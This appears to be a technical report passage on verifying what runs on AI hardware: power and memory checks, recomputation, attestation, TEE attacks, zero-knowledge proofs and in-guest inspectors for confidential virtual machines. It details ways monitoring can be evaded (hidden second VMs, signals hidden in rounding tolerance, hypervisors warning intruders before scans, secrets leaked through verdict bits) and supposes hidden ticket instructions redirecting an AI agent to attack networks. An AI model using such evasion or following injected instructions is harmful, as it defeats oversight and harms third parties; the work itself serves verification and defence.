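Each alarm would also take some work to resolve. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no model. A cloud tenant who serves several models and updates its software often would have to declare far more than three activities, and Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow.

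A verifier could wait for many GPUs to raise alarms together, since large training runs use many at once. It could also use a single meter for the whole building. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a day of observation had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm in 1,000 days. But that method would miss most undeclared work that lacks the rhythm of training.

### Recomputing a random sample

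Supply current shows only what kind of work is running. A verifier can test individual claims by repeating them. The operator records that a certain model, given a certain input, produced a certain output, and commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. The verifier picks some at random and runs them again. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is

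*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Checking 3,200 of them gives about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. For typical requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the check would take a few dozen ordinary server processors a day.

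Checking work by rerunning it is difficult because a second run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. GPUs round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU handles together. *DiFR* (2025) allows for this by scoring how far each token departs from a trusted rerun and measuring how much variation is normal on trusted hardware. The test is meant to catch a different model, a lower numerical precision or altered settings. But an operator could exploit any tolerance by hiding a message in the small differences or adding unreported requests to a batch.

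Cankaya found that most of this noise is predictable. With ordinary serving software, reruns matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU model, weights, division of work among GPUs, software versions and number of requests in each batch. The exceptions were a few programs in which the order of additions depends on chance timing. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduced about 71 million intermediate values of a small model's attention calculation, so the verifier may not need the same GPUs.

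A larger batch often changes the last digits of the other requests' results, so rounding can reveal an unreported request. This did not work when the GPU was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because batch size then made no difference. It also fails with some newer serving software, including DeepSeek's, which gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use software that leaves these rounding differences.

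Rerunning a request requires the input and the model's weights, which the workload owner has encrypted. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning it inside a TEE. The provider divides training or inference into blocks and records hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the values at the block boundaries. The customer has the TEE recompute chosen blocks and compare the results within a tolerance. Each block can be checked separately, so several TEEs can share the work. The exact matching in Cankaya's tests covers only inference. Training often uses operations whose order depends on timing, although developers can replace them.

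Recomputation detects false records but not missing ones. An operator that keeps perfect records of its chat service and none of its secret training run would pass every test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway between a data centre and the internet that would capture traffic for later checks, so that the verifier could draw its sample from a list the operator did not write. The design is only schematic, and training could largely escape it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, and that an operator can disguise or eliminate the little that leaves.

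### Accounting for all the compute

To find unrecorded work, a verifier has to account for the capacity that the declared work doesn't use. One way is to put random data in all the memory that the declared model leaves free, then use Monfared and colleagues' memory-residency challenge to test whether any of that data has left the GPU. The verifier could also run this test on the declared model's weights to check whether the model is loaded at all.

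Monfared and colleagues issued their challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, or about 60 an hour. If hidden work displaced the data 5 per cent of the time and the verifier recognised every late answer, the formula for random samples gives a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, that an hour of challenges would expose the hidden work. A hidden model small enough to fit beside the block would escape detection. The researchers propose mixing the GPU model's characteristic rounding errors into the challenge so that no other kind of chip could answer it.

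The verifier can also compare the energy a GPU used with the energy its declared work should have needed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows why this leaves a wide gap. The cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work consists of *C* operations, each costing between *r*_low and *r*_high, and the overhead is uncertain by Δ*E*, then

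hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × *C* + Δ*E*] / *r*_hidden

where *r*_hidden is the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU, show how much hidden work this allows. If the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, it performs about 131 trillion operations a second. Depending on the data, those operations could honestly use from 144 to 287 joules, and the overhead adds an uncertainty of 41 joules. An operator who does the declared work with as little energy as possible has 184 joules left. At half a trillionth of a joule each, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times what the chip could do in a second in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number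 format that runs twice as fast.

The bound of 1.16 on hidden work is a worst case, calculated as if hidden operations used only as much energy as multiplying zeros. In an attack on an A100, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Rerunning the declared work to measure how much energy it uses lowers the bound to 0.34, but only if the verifier can also observe the GPU's clock speed, and no method for doing so is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work resembles two particular language-model calculations and that the GPU never cools down. An energy meter on its own is therefore a weak check on one GPU, and nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole data centre.

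### The second virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine can prove by attestation that it is running only the approved chat software. But the operator's hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server and load a training program into it. Neither machine can inspect the other, because the isolation that keeps the hypervisor out also keeps out other virtual machines. The first machine's attestation is still correct, but it describes only that machine, so adding more checks inside it would not detect the training program.

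The second guest needs GPUs of its own. The hypervisor could give each guest four of the server's eight, or give the second guest all eight at night and return them to the chat service by morning. The cloud company would know, because its hypervisor assigns every GPU, but a treaty inspector would not.

Even a small share of a large data centre may be enough. If it has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 1 per cent of them provide

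0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

At that ideal speed, a secret training run would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. It would take almost 32 years to reach 10^26, the level above which a US executive order temporarily required developers to report their models. An agreement with a low limit therefore needs much more complete accounts than one with a high limit. Even the most favourable energy bound, 5.9 per cent of one A100, is looser than the 1 per cent in this example.

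To rule out a second guest, the verifier would have to tie every GPU to declared work at every moment. It could send memory challenges to all the declared GPUs at once, so that no GPU could answer for a busy neighbour as well as for itself. An operator could still answer with unlisted GPUs, but it would gain little, since it could run the secret work on those instead. Monfared and colleagues report tests only on single GPUs, so it is unclear how well this would work across a data centre.

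The verifier would then depend on a complete list of GPUs, including any at other sites. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a load of that size but could not tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI. An operator that generated its own power would not appear in the company's records.

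## Can attestation replace inspection?

Power readings and memory challenges show only roughly what a GPU is doing. Attestation can identify the software, because the chip measures what the guest loads at launch and signs the result. If the signature covered everything that mattered, a supervisor would not need to look inside the virtual machine.

Suppose the tenant in the overnight case replaces its chat service with an AI agent that reads customers' support tickets, searches the web and runs commands on outside servers to fix the reported problems. The cloud company worries that the agent might break into someone else's network. The tenant won't open its virtual machine to inspection, but it offers an attestation.

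### One attestation, step by step

The process begins before the guest runs. The hypervisor hands the guest's first pages of memory, one at a time, to the small security processor on the AMD chip. As Asad and colleagues describe, that processor combines them into a single hash:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

The launch measurement is the digest after the last page, computed with SHA-384, a standard hash function. Each step's input includes the previous digest, so the launch measurement changes if anyone alters one byte, moves a page to another address or loads the same pages in a different order.

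Next, whoever wants the proof sends the guest a nonce, a random number used only once. The guest asks the security processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes to include in it. Those bytes can hold a hash of the nonce and the public key for the guest's encrypted connection. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the public key is meant to show that the connection ends inside the guest the report describes.

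The security processor then signs the report, which contains the measurement, 64 bytes supplied by the guest, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware versions, so each chip has its own key and gets a new one after a firmware update. Anyone can check the signature using AMD's certificates.

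The GPU signs a separate report with its own key, also fused in at manufacture. NVIDIA runs a service that checks this report and the processor's measurements against reference values, which are the measurements that approved software and firmware should produce. The processor's report alone would not show whether the GPU was in confidential mode.

If everything matches, a key server sends the guest the key that decrypts the model's weights. Without the key, a guest with the wrong software has only an encrypted file and cannot run the model.

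Attestation is more useful to the tenant than to the cloud company. The tenant wants to know whether the company started the right software on a genuine chip. The company already knows much of what the measurement covers, because its hypervisor supplied the guest's first memory pages. But it has not seen the files that the guest later decrypts from its own disk, and those may include most of the agent.

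### What a launch report supports

The cloud company wants to establish that the guest loaded the expected code, that the code has not changed since, and that it behaves acceptably. A launch report supports only the first claim.

An attestation report doesn't show that the code is still unaltered, because the chip measures it only once, at launch. A report from a week later contains the same measurement, even if an attacker has since taken over the guest's kernel. The encryption keeps the hypervisor from changing the code unnoticed, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who gets in over the network through a flaw in the guest's own software. The later report also gives the current firmware version, and AMD's newest format lists which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now.

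Intel's TDX has four extra registers for recording what happens after launch, one of which can log events from running applications, according to Eisoldt and colleagues. Software in the guest adds each event to a running hash, so nobody can delete an earlier entry. But that software also controls what is recorded, so a compromised kernel could stop recording.

Asad and colleagues write that a measurement "is identity, not behavior". The attested part of the tenant's agent may be a short program that passes text to the model, reads the reply and calls whichever tool the reply names. The program is the same whether the agent is resetting a password or scanning a stranger's network. Hidden instructions in a support ticket could switch the agent from the first task to the second without changing the measured code. The tools run on other machines, which the tenant's attestation doesn't cover,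 and the agent may write and run programs that did not exist at launch.

Attestation is more useful when the measured code contains a restriction. If the program is written to call only tools on a fixed list, and the measurement includes that list, the attestation report is evidence that the agent started with that restriction. The cloud company would still need to know that the program enforces the list correctly and that no permitted tool can do the same harm as an excluded one.

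### What the measurement leaves out

Even the claim about what was loaded holds only for what the measurement includes. Eisoldt and colleagues note that AMD's launch measurement typically covers just the virtual firmware, the software that starts before the operating system. A later technique adds hashes of the kernel, its start-up options and the initial file system. Asad and colleagues point out that even then the measurement leaves out file systems that the guest mounts from disk and code that it downloads.

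For an agent, those files can matter more than the program. A settings file might list the tools the agent may use, and a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) might disable the log of its actions. Two agents with very different permissions could therefore produce identical measurements. The developer can prevent this by putting a hash of the settings into the measured start-up options and having the first program check the settings file against that hash.

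WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how easily a large company can miss such gaps. Meta built the system so that AI could summarise users' messages inside TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs without Meta being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into reviewing it before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

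Attestation can pass on a compromised system if the attack uses data that was not measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two such cases. WhatsApp's system read settings from configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used the settings to load extra code that copied every message to another server. The guest virtual machine also accepted unmeasured tables in which the hypervisor describes the machine's hardware. A hostile hypervisor could have listed fake devices in them and gained access to the guest's memory.

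Other gaps were in how the system used the report. WhatsApp's app accepted the firmware version given in the report, which compromised firmware could falsify, without checking it against the version in AMD's signed certificate. The report also contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server, which users' phones would have trusted indefinitely.

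Meta fixed all four problems. It now restricts what the settings may contain, verifies the hardware tables at start-up, checks the firmware version against the certificate and ties each report to a single connection. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation errors, not to the TEE model, and expects other companies to make the same errors. Someone relying on attestation would have had no warning of Meta's flaws, because the check succeeded each time.

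Tying a report to the right machine takes more than adding a nonce. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attacks that divert a connection. The user's software verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. This is possible because the protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. SC Media names Private Processing among the affected systems.

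### From a measurement to source code

A launch measurement is a string of 384 bits. It tells a verifier nothing unless the verifier knows which source code produces it. The cleanest solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets the same bytes and therefore the same measurement. Even a small difference, such as a date that the compiler writes into a file, changes the measurement. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards reproducible images but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

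A public log can also help. If every image has to appear in a log that outsiders can read, a company cannot easily show auditors one version and give a particular user another. A second audit of the WhatsApp system (NCC Group, 2025) covered the "transparency proofs" for the TEE images and the model's prompts.

Both approaches work best with code that the owner is willing to publish. The tenant in the example may regard its agent's software and prompts as trade secrets. It could show them in confidence to an auditor, who would build the software and publish only the expected measurement. A hash of the weights could show that the running model is the one the auditor tested, without revealing the weights. The cloud company would then have to trust the auditor, and every update would need another audit. Under a treaty, both sides would have to accept the same auditor, which may be harder than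 setting up the cryptography.

### When evidence is missing or out of date

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of a reference architecture for confidential AI, calls for systems to fail closed throughout, which means stopping when they cannot complete a check rather than carrying on (failing open). The table gives the results an installer should see when testing a new system.

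| Condition | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Unapproved guest image or altered launch settings | The guest gets no key |
| GPU not in confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails |
| Certificates or other supporting data missing or expired | Attestation fails before key release |
| Key server down, or its policy refuses the request | The workload stops with an error that gives the cause |
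| Model provider has disabled the key | The model cannot be decrypted at start-up |
| Someone attempts a debugging or administrator login | The attempt fails, or follows an emergency procedure that exposes neither model nor keys |

Failing closed also stops permitted work. An expired certificate blocks an honest tenant, and an outage at the key server could keep every restarting guest offline. NVIDIA therefore asks for a specific reason with each refusal, such as a changed measurement or a missing certificate. The cloud company can also use these messages to learn something about a guest it cannot read. A changed measurement deserves more attention than an expired certificate because it could mean that someone tampered with the image.

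All these checks protect the start of a workload. NVIDIA describes the exchange as "typically a one-time startup event", so later requests don't have to wait for it. But once the guest has the key and has decrypted the weights, withholding the key can't stop the workload while it is running. If the cloud company discovered that a running agent was attacking a network, the model provider could disable the key at once, but the agent would continue until something restarted it.

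Asking for a fresh report every hour could reveal outdated firmware or, with TDX, a recorded change to the software. But a bad report doesn't stop the guest unless the hypervisor or a person acts on it, or the workload depends on a licence that it has to keep renewing.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret and reporting accurate measurements. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published at least eight attacks that undermine TEEs' protections, and several of them let an attacker forge attestation reports.

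Four of the attacks require physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM targeted Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects part of an application, on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) indicates that WireTap could recover some of the protected data. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, so SGX also matters for confidential virtual machines.

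TEE.fail extended the threat to newer servers with DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With an attestation key, an attacker could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run an AI workload outside any TEE. The fourth attack, described in SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, gave researchers full control of protected virtual machines on TDX and let them forge attestation, but its effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. The extra hardware costs less than $200, and no simple software patch will fix the weakness.

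The manufacturers have mostly replied that they never promised to withstand physical attacks. AMD gives this reason for having no plans to mitigate TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and for not mitigating another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also considers TEE.fail out of scope, and both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. However, AMD's current firmware does check for one kind of memory tampering at start-up, and the attestation report shows whether the check was completed. Intel plans better attestation for TDX as it phases out SGX, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* gives no date for the improvement.

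Attacks by a hostile host without physical access are more awkward for AMD, because SEV-SNP is designed to resist them. One such attack, Fabricked, could read a guest's memory and forge its attestation reports, with a 100 per cent success rate according to Tom's Hardware. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German computer security research centre CISPA, describes an attack that threatened the integrity of protected guests on AMD chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5 without reading their memory.

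Two more attacks followed in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that both expose data in SEV-SNP guests and that Mior can also alter memory and forge attestation reports. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior and a microcode fix for Skyfall, both dated August.

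A verifier can benefit from such fixes by rejecting reports from older firmware. The signing key changes with each firmware version, so a key stolen under an old version cannot sign reports for a new one. Asad and colleagues describe an attack that defeated this defence on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips. It extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, so the attacker could forge reports for any firmware version.

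A verifier can also accept reports only from chips on an approved list. Meta added controls over which processors its system trusts and now publishes the identities of authorised machines. Such a list blocks reports signed with a key stolen from an unlisted machine, but not reports signed with a key that the operator extracts from an approved chip. Some cloud providers also use an alternative AMD key that does not identify the chip.

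Forged reports are a minor worry for the cloud company in the overnight case, because it houses the machines and knows the identity of its chips. A valid signature is weak evidence for a treaty inspector unless the servers are physically protected.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it, and it relies on mathematics instead of a chip's signing key. The model's owner first publishes a commitment *C* to the weights *W*, which fixes them without disclosing them. For an input *x* and a reply *y*, the owner then proves that it knows weights for which

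Commit(*W*) = *C* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*

Here *f* is the calculation the model performs. The verifier doesn't need the weights to check the proof, and checking it takes much less work than running the model.

Producing the proof takes most of the computing. The prover has to translate the calculation into equations over whole numbers and show that all of them hold. A typical language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment), so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. Proving a reply still takes several orders of magnitude more computing than generating it. If it takes a thousand times as much, a reply generated in one second would need nearly 17 minutes of proving on the same hardware.

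Random sampling could make this more affordable. If proving costs *k* times as much as running the model and the verifier demands proofs for a fraction *q* of the replies, the total cost rises by a factor of

1 + *qk*

With *k* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.001, the total doubles. As with recomputation, the owner would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones it must prove.

Homomorphic encryption hides the input from the host but does not prove that the host ran the agreed program. A dishonest host could apply some other program *g* to the ciphertext, and the data owner would decrypt *g*(*x*) without noticing. Preventing this requires a proof on top of the encryption, which adds computation. Even without a proof, the overhead that Forough and colleagues give makes homomorphic encryption impractical for large models.

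| | TEE with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of which program ran | What the guest loaded at launch | Strong, for each reply proved | None |
| Input hidden from the host | Yes | No, if the host produces the proof | Yes |
| Trust in the chip's manufacturer | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Extra computing | A few per cent for well-tuned serving | Several orders of magnitude | 100 to 10,000 times |

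Neither cryptographic method would settle the cloud company's worry about the agent. A proof could show that the committed model produced a certain command from a certain ticket, but it would be equally valid if the command broke into a network. It also wouldn't show what else was running on the same GPUs. With homomorphic encryption, the agent couldn't search the web by itself, because the search engine needs a readable query and only the data owner can decrypt it.

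## Can an inspector run inside the encrypted workload?

An attestation identifies the program that the tenant's AI agent started from, but it doesn't show the cloud company what the agent has done since. Finding that out requires reading the guest's memory while the agent runs. The hypervisor can't do this, but a program inside the guest can, because the processor decrypts memory for code that runs there. Several research teams have built inspectors that work this way or in a similar way. All of them report to the workload owner, so a host that distrusts the owner would need a different arrangement.

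### Inspection from outside

Virtual machine introspection means reading a virtual machine's memory and registers from the hypervisor to find intruders. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed it in 2003. It is useful against rootkits, malware that takes over the kernel and falsifies what the machine's own tools display. A rootkit might hide a process by altering the system call that lists running programs. The hypervisor can still find the process by reading the kernel's own list directly from memory, following the pointer from each entry to the next. It can also pause the machine so that nothing changes during the scan. Google Cloud also searches for cryptocurrency miners from the hypervisor.

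Confidential computing prevents the host from reading the guest's memory, which rules out inspection from outside. Ordinary security software inside the guest is a poor substitute, since a rootkit that controls the kernel can switch it off. The inspector has to run inside the guest, where it can read the memory, but be protected from the guest's kernel.

### 00SEVen, step by step

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) runs an inspector inside the encrypted guest, using a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP that divides the guest into four privilege levels (0 to 3). Software at level 0 can read all of the guest's memory and decide which pages the other levels may read, write or execute. The operating system normally runs at level 0, and the other levels stay empty. 00SEVen puts its inspector at level 0 and moves the operating system to level 1, where it works as before but cannot access the inspector.

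To start a scan, the owner's computer connects to the inspector through a relay on the host that carries only encrypted messages. The inspector ties the connection to an attestation report. The report gives the privilege level of the software that requested it, so a rootkit at level 1 cannot pose as the inspector.

The owner then tells the inspector to pause the operating system. The inspector passes the request to the hypervisor and changes a setting in the saved registers of each of the operating system's virtual processors, which prevents the chip from running them. If the hypervisor hasn't actually paused the system, the registers are still in use, so the change fails and the owner sees that the scan isn't progressing.

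During the scan, the owner's software sends memory addresses, and the inspector returns the contents. The owner's software interprets them, which keeps the inspector small, at about 13,300 lines of code. Schwarz and Rossow ran ten checks, including listing processes and open files and looking for keyloggers and altered system calls. They also detected four publicly available rootkits, in 131 to 282 milliseconds each over a local network. Given a suspicious internet address, another check found the process connected to it in 122 milliseconds. The cloud company would want to run this kind of check on an agent it suspects of attacking a network.

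When the owner's software ran on the same host and did not encrypt its messages, the ten checks took 1.9 per cent longer than ordinary introspection of an unprotected machine. Encrypting the messages raised the overhead to 6.9 per cent, and running the software on another computer raised it to 20 per cent, with typical scans taking 69 to 204 milliseconds. Each scan pauses the operating system until it finishes, so a 204-millisecond scan every minute would pause it for 0.34 per cent of the day. The inspector uses no processor time between scans, but it reserves 256 megabytes of memory by default.

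The inspector can also set a trap that fires when something writes to a chosen page. Each trap takes about 0.76 milliseconds on the same host, compared with 0.013 milliseconds with ordinary introspection, so traps are only practical for pages that rarely change.

The design assumes that the hypervisor does not help the intruder. The hypervisor schedules the inspector, so it could delay a scan and signal the malware to erase its traces first. A cloud company has little reason to do this, but an outside verifier has to expect collusion when an AI developer runs its own data centre.

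### Veil, TETD and RealmEye

*A Protected Services Framework for Confidential Virtual Machines* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) describes Veil, which uses the same AMD privilege levels to guard parts of the guest. Veil prevents changes to the kernel's code, runs sensitive programs where the kernel cannot read them, and keeps system logs where the kernel cannot alter them. Programs that used these services ran 2 to 64 per cent slower, and other programs showed no noticeable slowdown. A supervisor could use such a protected log to record the AI agent's tool calls. An attacker who later took over the kernel could add false entries but not delete the earlier ones.

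*TETD* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspector for Intel's TDX built without using privilege levels. The inspector has its own virtual processor and its own region of the guest's memory. While it sleeps, the hypervisor has Intel's trusted module block access to that region. Before waking the inspector, the hypervisor pauses the rest of the guest. The hypervisor controls access to the region without ever reading it.

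With an inspector that did nothing, 100 such pauses a second slowed the guest by up to 6.8 per cent. A working inspector copied about 2 gigabytes of memory in 3.1 seconds after the researchers deliberately crashed the guest's kernel, but it can't read the registers of the guest's other virtual processors.

TETD protects the inspector from the guest's kernel only if the hypervisor follows the procedure. This is a serious weakness for an owner who distrusts the host. It would matter much less to a cloud company inspecting its tenant, because the company trusts its own hypervisor.

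On Arm's platform, a layer of trusted firmware manages the confidential virtual machines. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the inspector in that firmware, so it adds no code to the guest. The firmware can also schedule scans itself, so the hypervisor doesn't know about them in advance and can't warn the guest. Qu and colleagues report no test of this timed mode, but scans on request found a real rootkit's hidden process and altered system calls. They tested on a simulator because nobody yet sells chips with Arm's protection. The simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, so its timings are a poor guide to the slowdown on real hardware.

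| System | Where the inspector runs | What it can read | What the host could still do | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00SEVen (AMD) | In the guest, at the top privilege level | All guest memory and registers | Delay a scan and warn an intruder | 69–204 ms per scan; no slowdown between scans |
| Veil (AMD) | In the guest, at the top privilege level | All guest memory | Stop the guest | 2–64% for programs that use its services |
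| TETD (Intel) | In the guest, with its own memory and processor | Guest memory the owner has allowed, but not other processors' registers | Expose the inspector to the guest's kernel | Up to 6.8% at 100 pauses a second |
| RealmEye (Arm) | In firmware outside the guest | All guest memory and registers | Refuse to run the guest or pass on requests | Simulator figures only |

### An inspector that both sides accept

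If the tenant ran 00SEVen every night and sent the cloud company the results, the company would be relying on the party it suspects, because the tenant's own software would interpret the memory. The rootkit checks also wouldn't help against a tenant who deliberately uses an AI agent to attack networks, since that tenant doesn't need a rootkit.

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) comes closer to what the company needs. Its monitor runs at AMD's level 0 and enforces a list of permitted programs signed by a trusted third party. At first it only records which programs run. The third party compares the record with its reference values and signs a list tied to that record. From then on, whenever the guest's kernel is about to make a program or library executable, the monitor hashes the code and allows or refuses it. It logs each decision in a running hash, which the tenant can check later.

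This makes programs slower to start. Starting a program with 4 kilobytes of code took 1.11 times as long as normal, and starting one with a megabyte took 9.19 times as long. The delay would hardly affect an AI service that loads its software once, but it might noticeably slow an agent that constantly launches programs.

The monitor relies on the guest's kernel to report each program before it runs. Mao and Chang assume that the kernel does so, which is reasonable when the tenant is the one being protected. If the tenant is the suspect, the company would also need to approve the kernel and prevent later changes to it, perhaps with Veil's protection. An AI agent could also write and run a harmful script without starting an unapproved program, because an approved Python interpreter reads the script as data.

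Nobody seems to have built an inspector for a host that distrusts its tenant, but one could combine parts of these systems:

1. The company and the tenant agree on a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the AI agent called any tool outside its permitted list in the past hour.
2. Each side builds the inspector from the same source code and confirms that it gets the same measurement. The tenant looks for ways the inspector could leak data, and the company checks that it really answers the question.
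3. The inspector starts at the guest's top privilege level. The company requests an attestation before it connects the guest to the network.
4. Every hour, the company sends a fresh random number. The inspector pauses the operating system, carries out the check, and signs a message containing the number and a pass or fail.

The inspector now has to do the interpreting inside the guest, because the company may see only the result. TETD's inspector already does its own interpreting, and it ran eight checks in 4 to 29 milliseconds each. That is several times faster than 00SEVen, although the two ran on different hardware and 00SEVen's times are estimated from a chart. But the code for interpreting makes an inspector harder to audit, and a bug in an inspector running at AMD's top level could expose everything in the guest.

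The hardest part is making sure the inspector looks in the right place. The record of tool calls is in the memory of the tenant's program, in a format the tenant chose. A dishonest tenant could keep a harmless-looking record there and make other calls by a route the inspector doesn't check. The company would therefore have to approve both the inspector and the part of the AI agent that makes the calls.

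### How much can a verdict reveal?

Even a pass or fail carries information. If a message can take *m* values and the company receives *n* messages, they can reveal at most

*n* × log₂ *m* bits

An inspector that reports pass or fail every hour releases 8,760 bits a year, or about 1.1 kilobytes. Copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights at that rate would take about 128 million years. Passwords and keys are far smaller, and an inspector with a hidden flaw could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under 11 days. RealmEye's scan result is 16 bytes long, and a host that received one in readable form every hour could collect about 140 kilobytes a year.

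An inspector that leaked a key this way would have to report many failures, which the tenant would notice. If the tenant stops the reports after the first failure, a year of hourly reports has only 8,761 possible outcomes, because the failure can come in any of the 8,760 hours or not at all. The inspector could then leak only about 13 bits through its verdicts that year. The tenant therefore has good reason to insist on seeing every verdict before the company does.

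The limit holds only if nothing else about the message varies. The inspector has to reply at a fixed time, because a delay could carry information. It needs a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, since a choice among several could hide extra bits. The question has to stay fixed too. A company that could ask a new one every hour might work out the tenant's secret prompt letter by letter.

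Even if a result is encrypted, the host may be able to tell when it changes. RealmEye's prototype uses a fixed key, and Qu and colleagues mention no random value in the message. Without one, identical results would produce identical ciphertexts.

### If the inspector goes silent

A missing verdict could result from the company's hypervisor, a network fault, a crash of the inspector or interference by the tenant. Schwarz and Rossow point out that malware at level 1 can disrupt 00SEVen's messages by tampering with the memory they pass through, and a dishonest tenant could do the same. If the company checks its hypervisor and network and finds no fault, the remaining possible causes are a crash and interference by the tenant.

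How much silence should worry the company depends on how often it occurs innocently. Suppose one tenant in 1,000 is misusing its agent, an honest tenant's inspector misses 1 per cent of its reports, and a dishonest tenant suppresses half of them. After one missing report, the probability of misuse is

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 4.8%

The probability of misuse has risen almost fiftyfold, but the tenant is still probably honest. Three missing reports in a row would raise it to 99 per cent if each had an independent cause. The causes are often linked, though, because a crashed inspector sends no reports until somebody restarts it. The company should treat a missing report as a failed check that calls for some response, but not as proof of misuse.

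An outside verifier learns less from the inspector's silence, because the platform operator can stop the inspector at any time by not scheduling it, and the verifier cannot examine the hypervisor to find out whether that happened. The operator can blame a fault, and an honest tenant cannot prove that its host was responsible.

### What the inspector can see of the GPU

00SEVen, TETD and RealmEye read the memory that the main processor uses. A language model does most of its computation in the GPU's memory, and none of the three teams tested an inspector on that memory.

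The design determines how much readable data passes through the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of getting confidential data to a GPU or similar chip. In one, only the chip holds the key, and the main processor forwards ciphertext. An inspector on the main processor would then learn almost nothing about the content. In the other, a program in a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the chip. An inspector in that TEE could read the users' prompts and the model's replies.

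NVIDIA's confidential mode works in the second way when the guest is a confidential virtual machine. The inspector could also see the weights as the guest loads them and the commands the guest's driver prepares for the GPU. These commands might show whether the guest is training a model, unless the tenant disguises them.

The intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, as do the weights once the guest has deleted its own copy. With the GPU's debugging features off, the inspector would need the tenant's driver to copy the data back. Pausing the guest's processors doesn't immediately stop the GPU, because it can continue with commands it has already received. A scan of the guest's memory and the GPU's might therefore combine data from different moments.

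This gap matters more for finding a hidden training run than for checking the tenant's AI agent. The agent's model runs on the GPU, but a program on the main processor has to turn the model's output into text commands and send them to the outside server. An inspector that can identify this program can read the commands there.

### Safety filters in private AI services

A list of permitted tools cannot catch harmful use of those tools, so the service also needs a safety filter, a classifier that reads prompts and replies and blocks the harmful ones. AI companies usually run such filters on conversations they can read. If a service hides conversations from its operator, the filter has to run inside the protected area.

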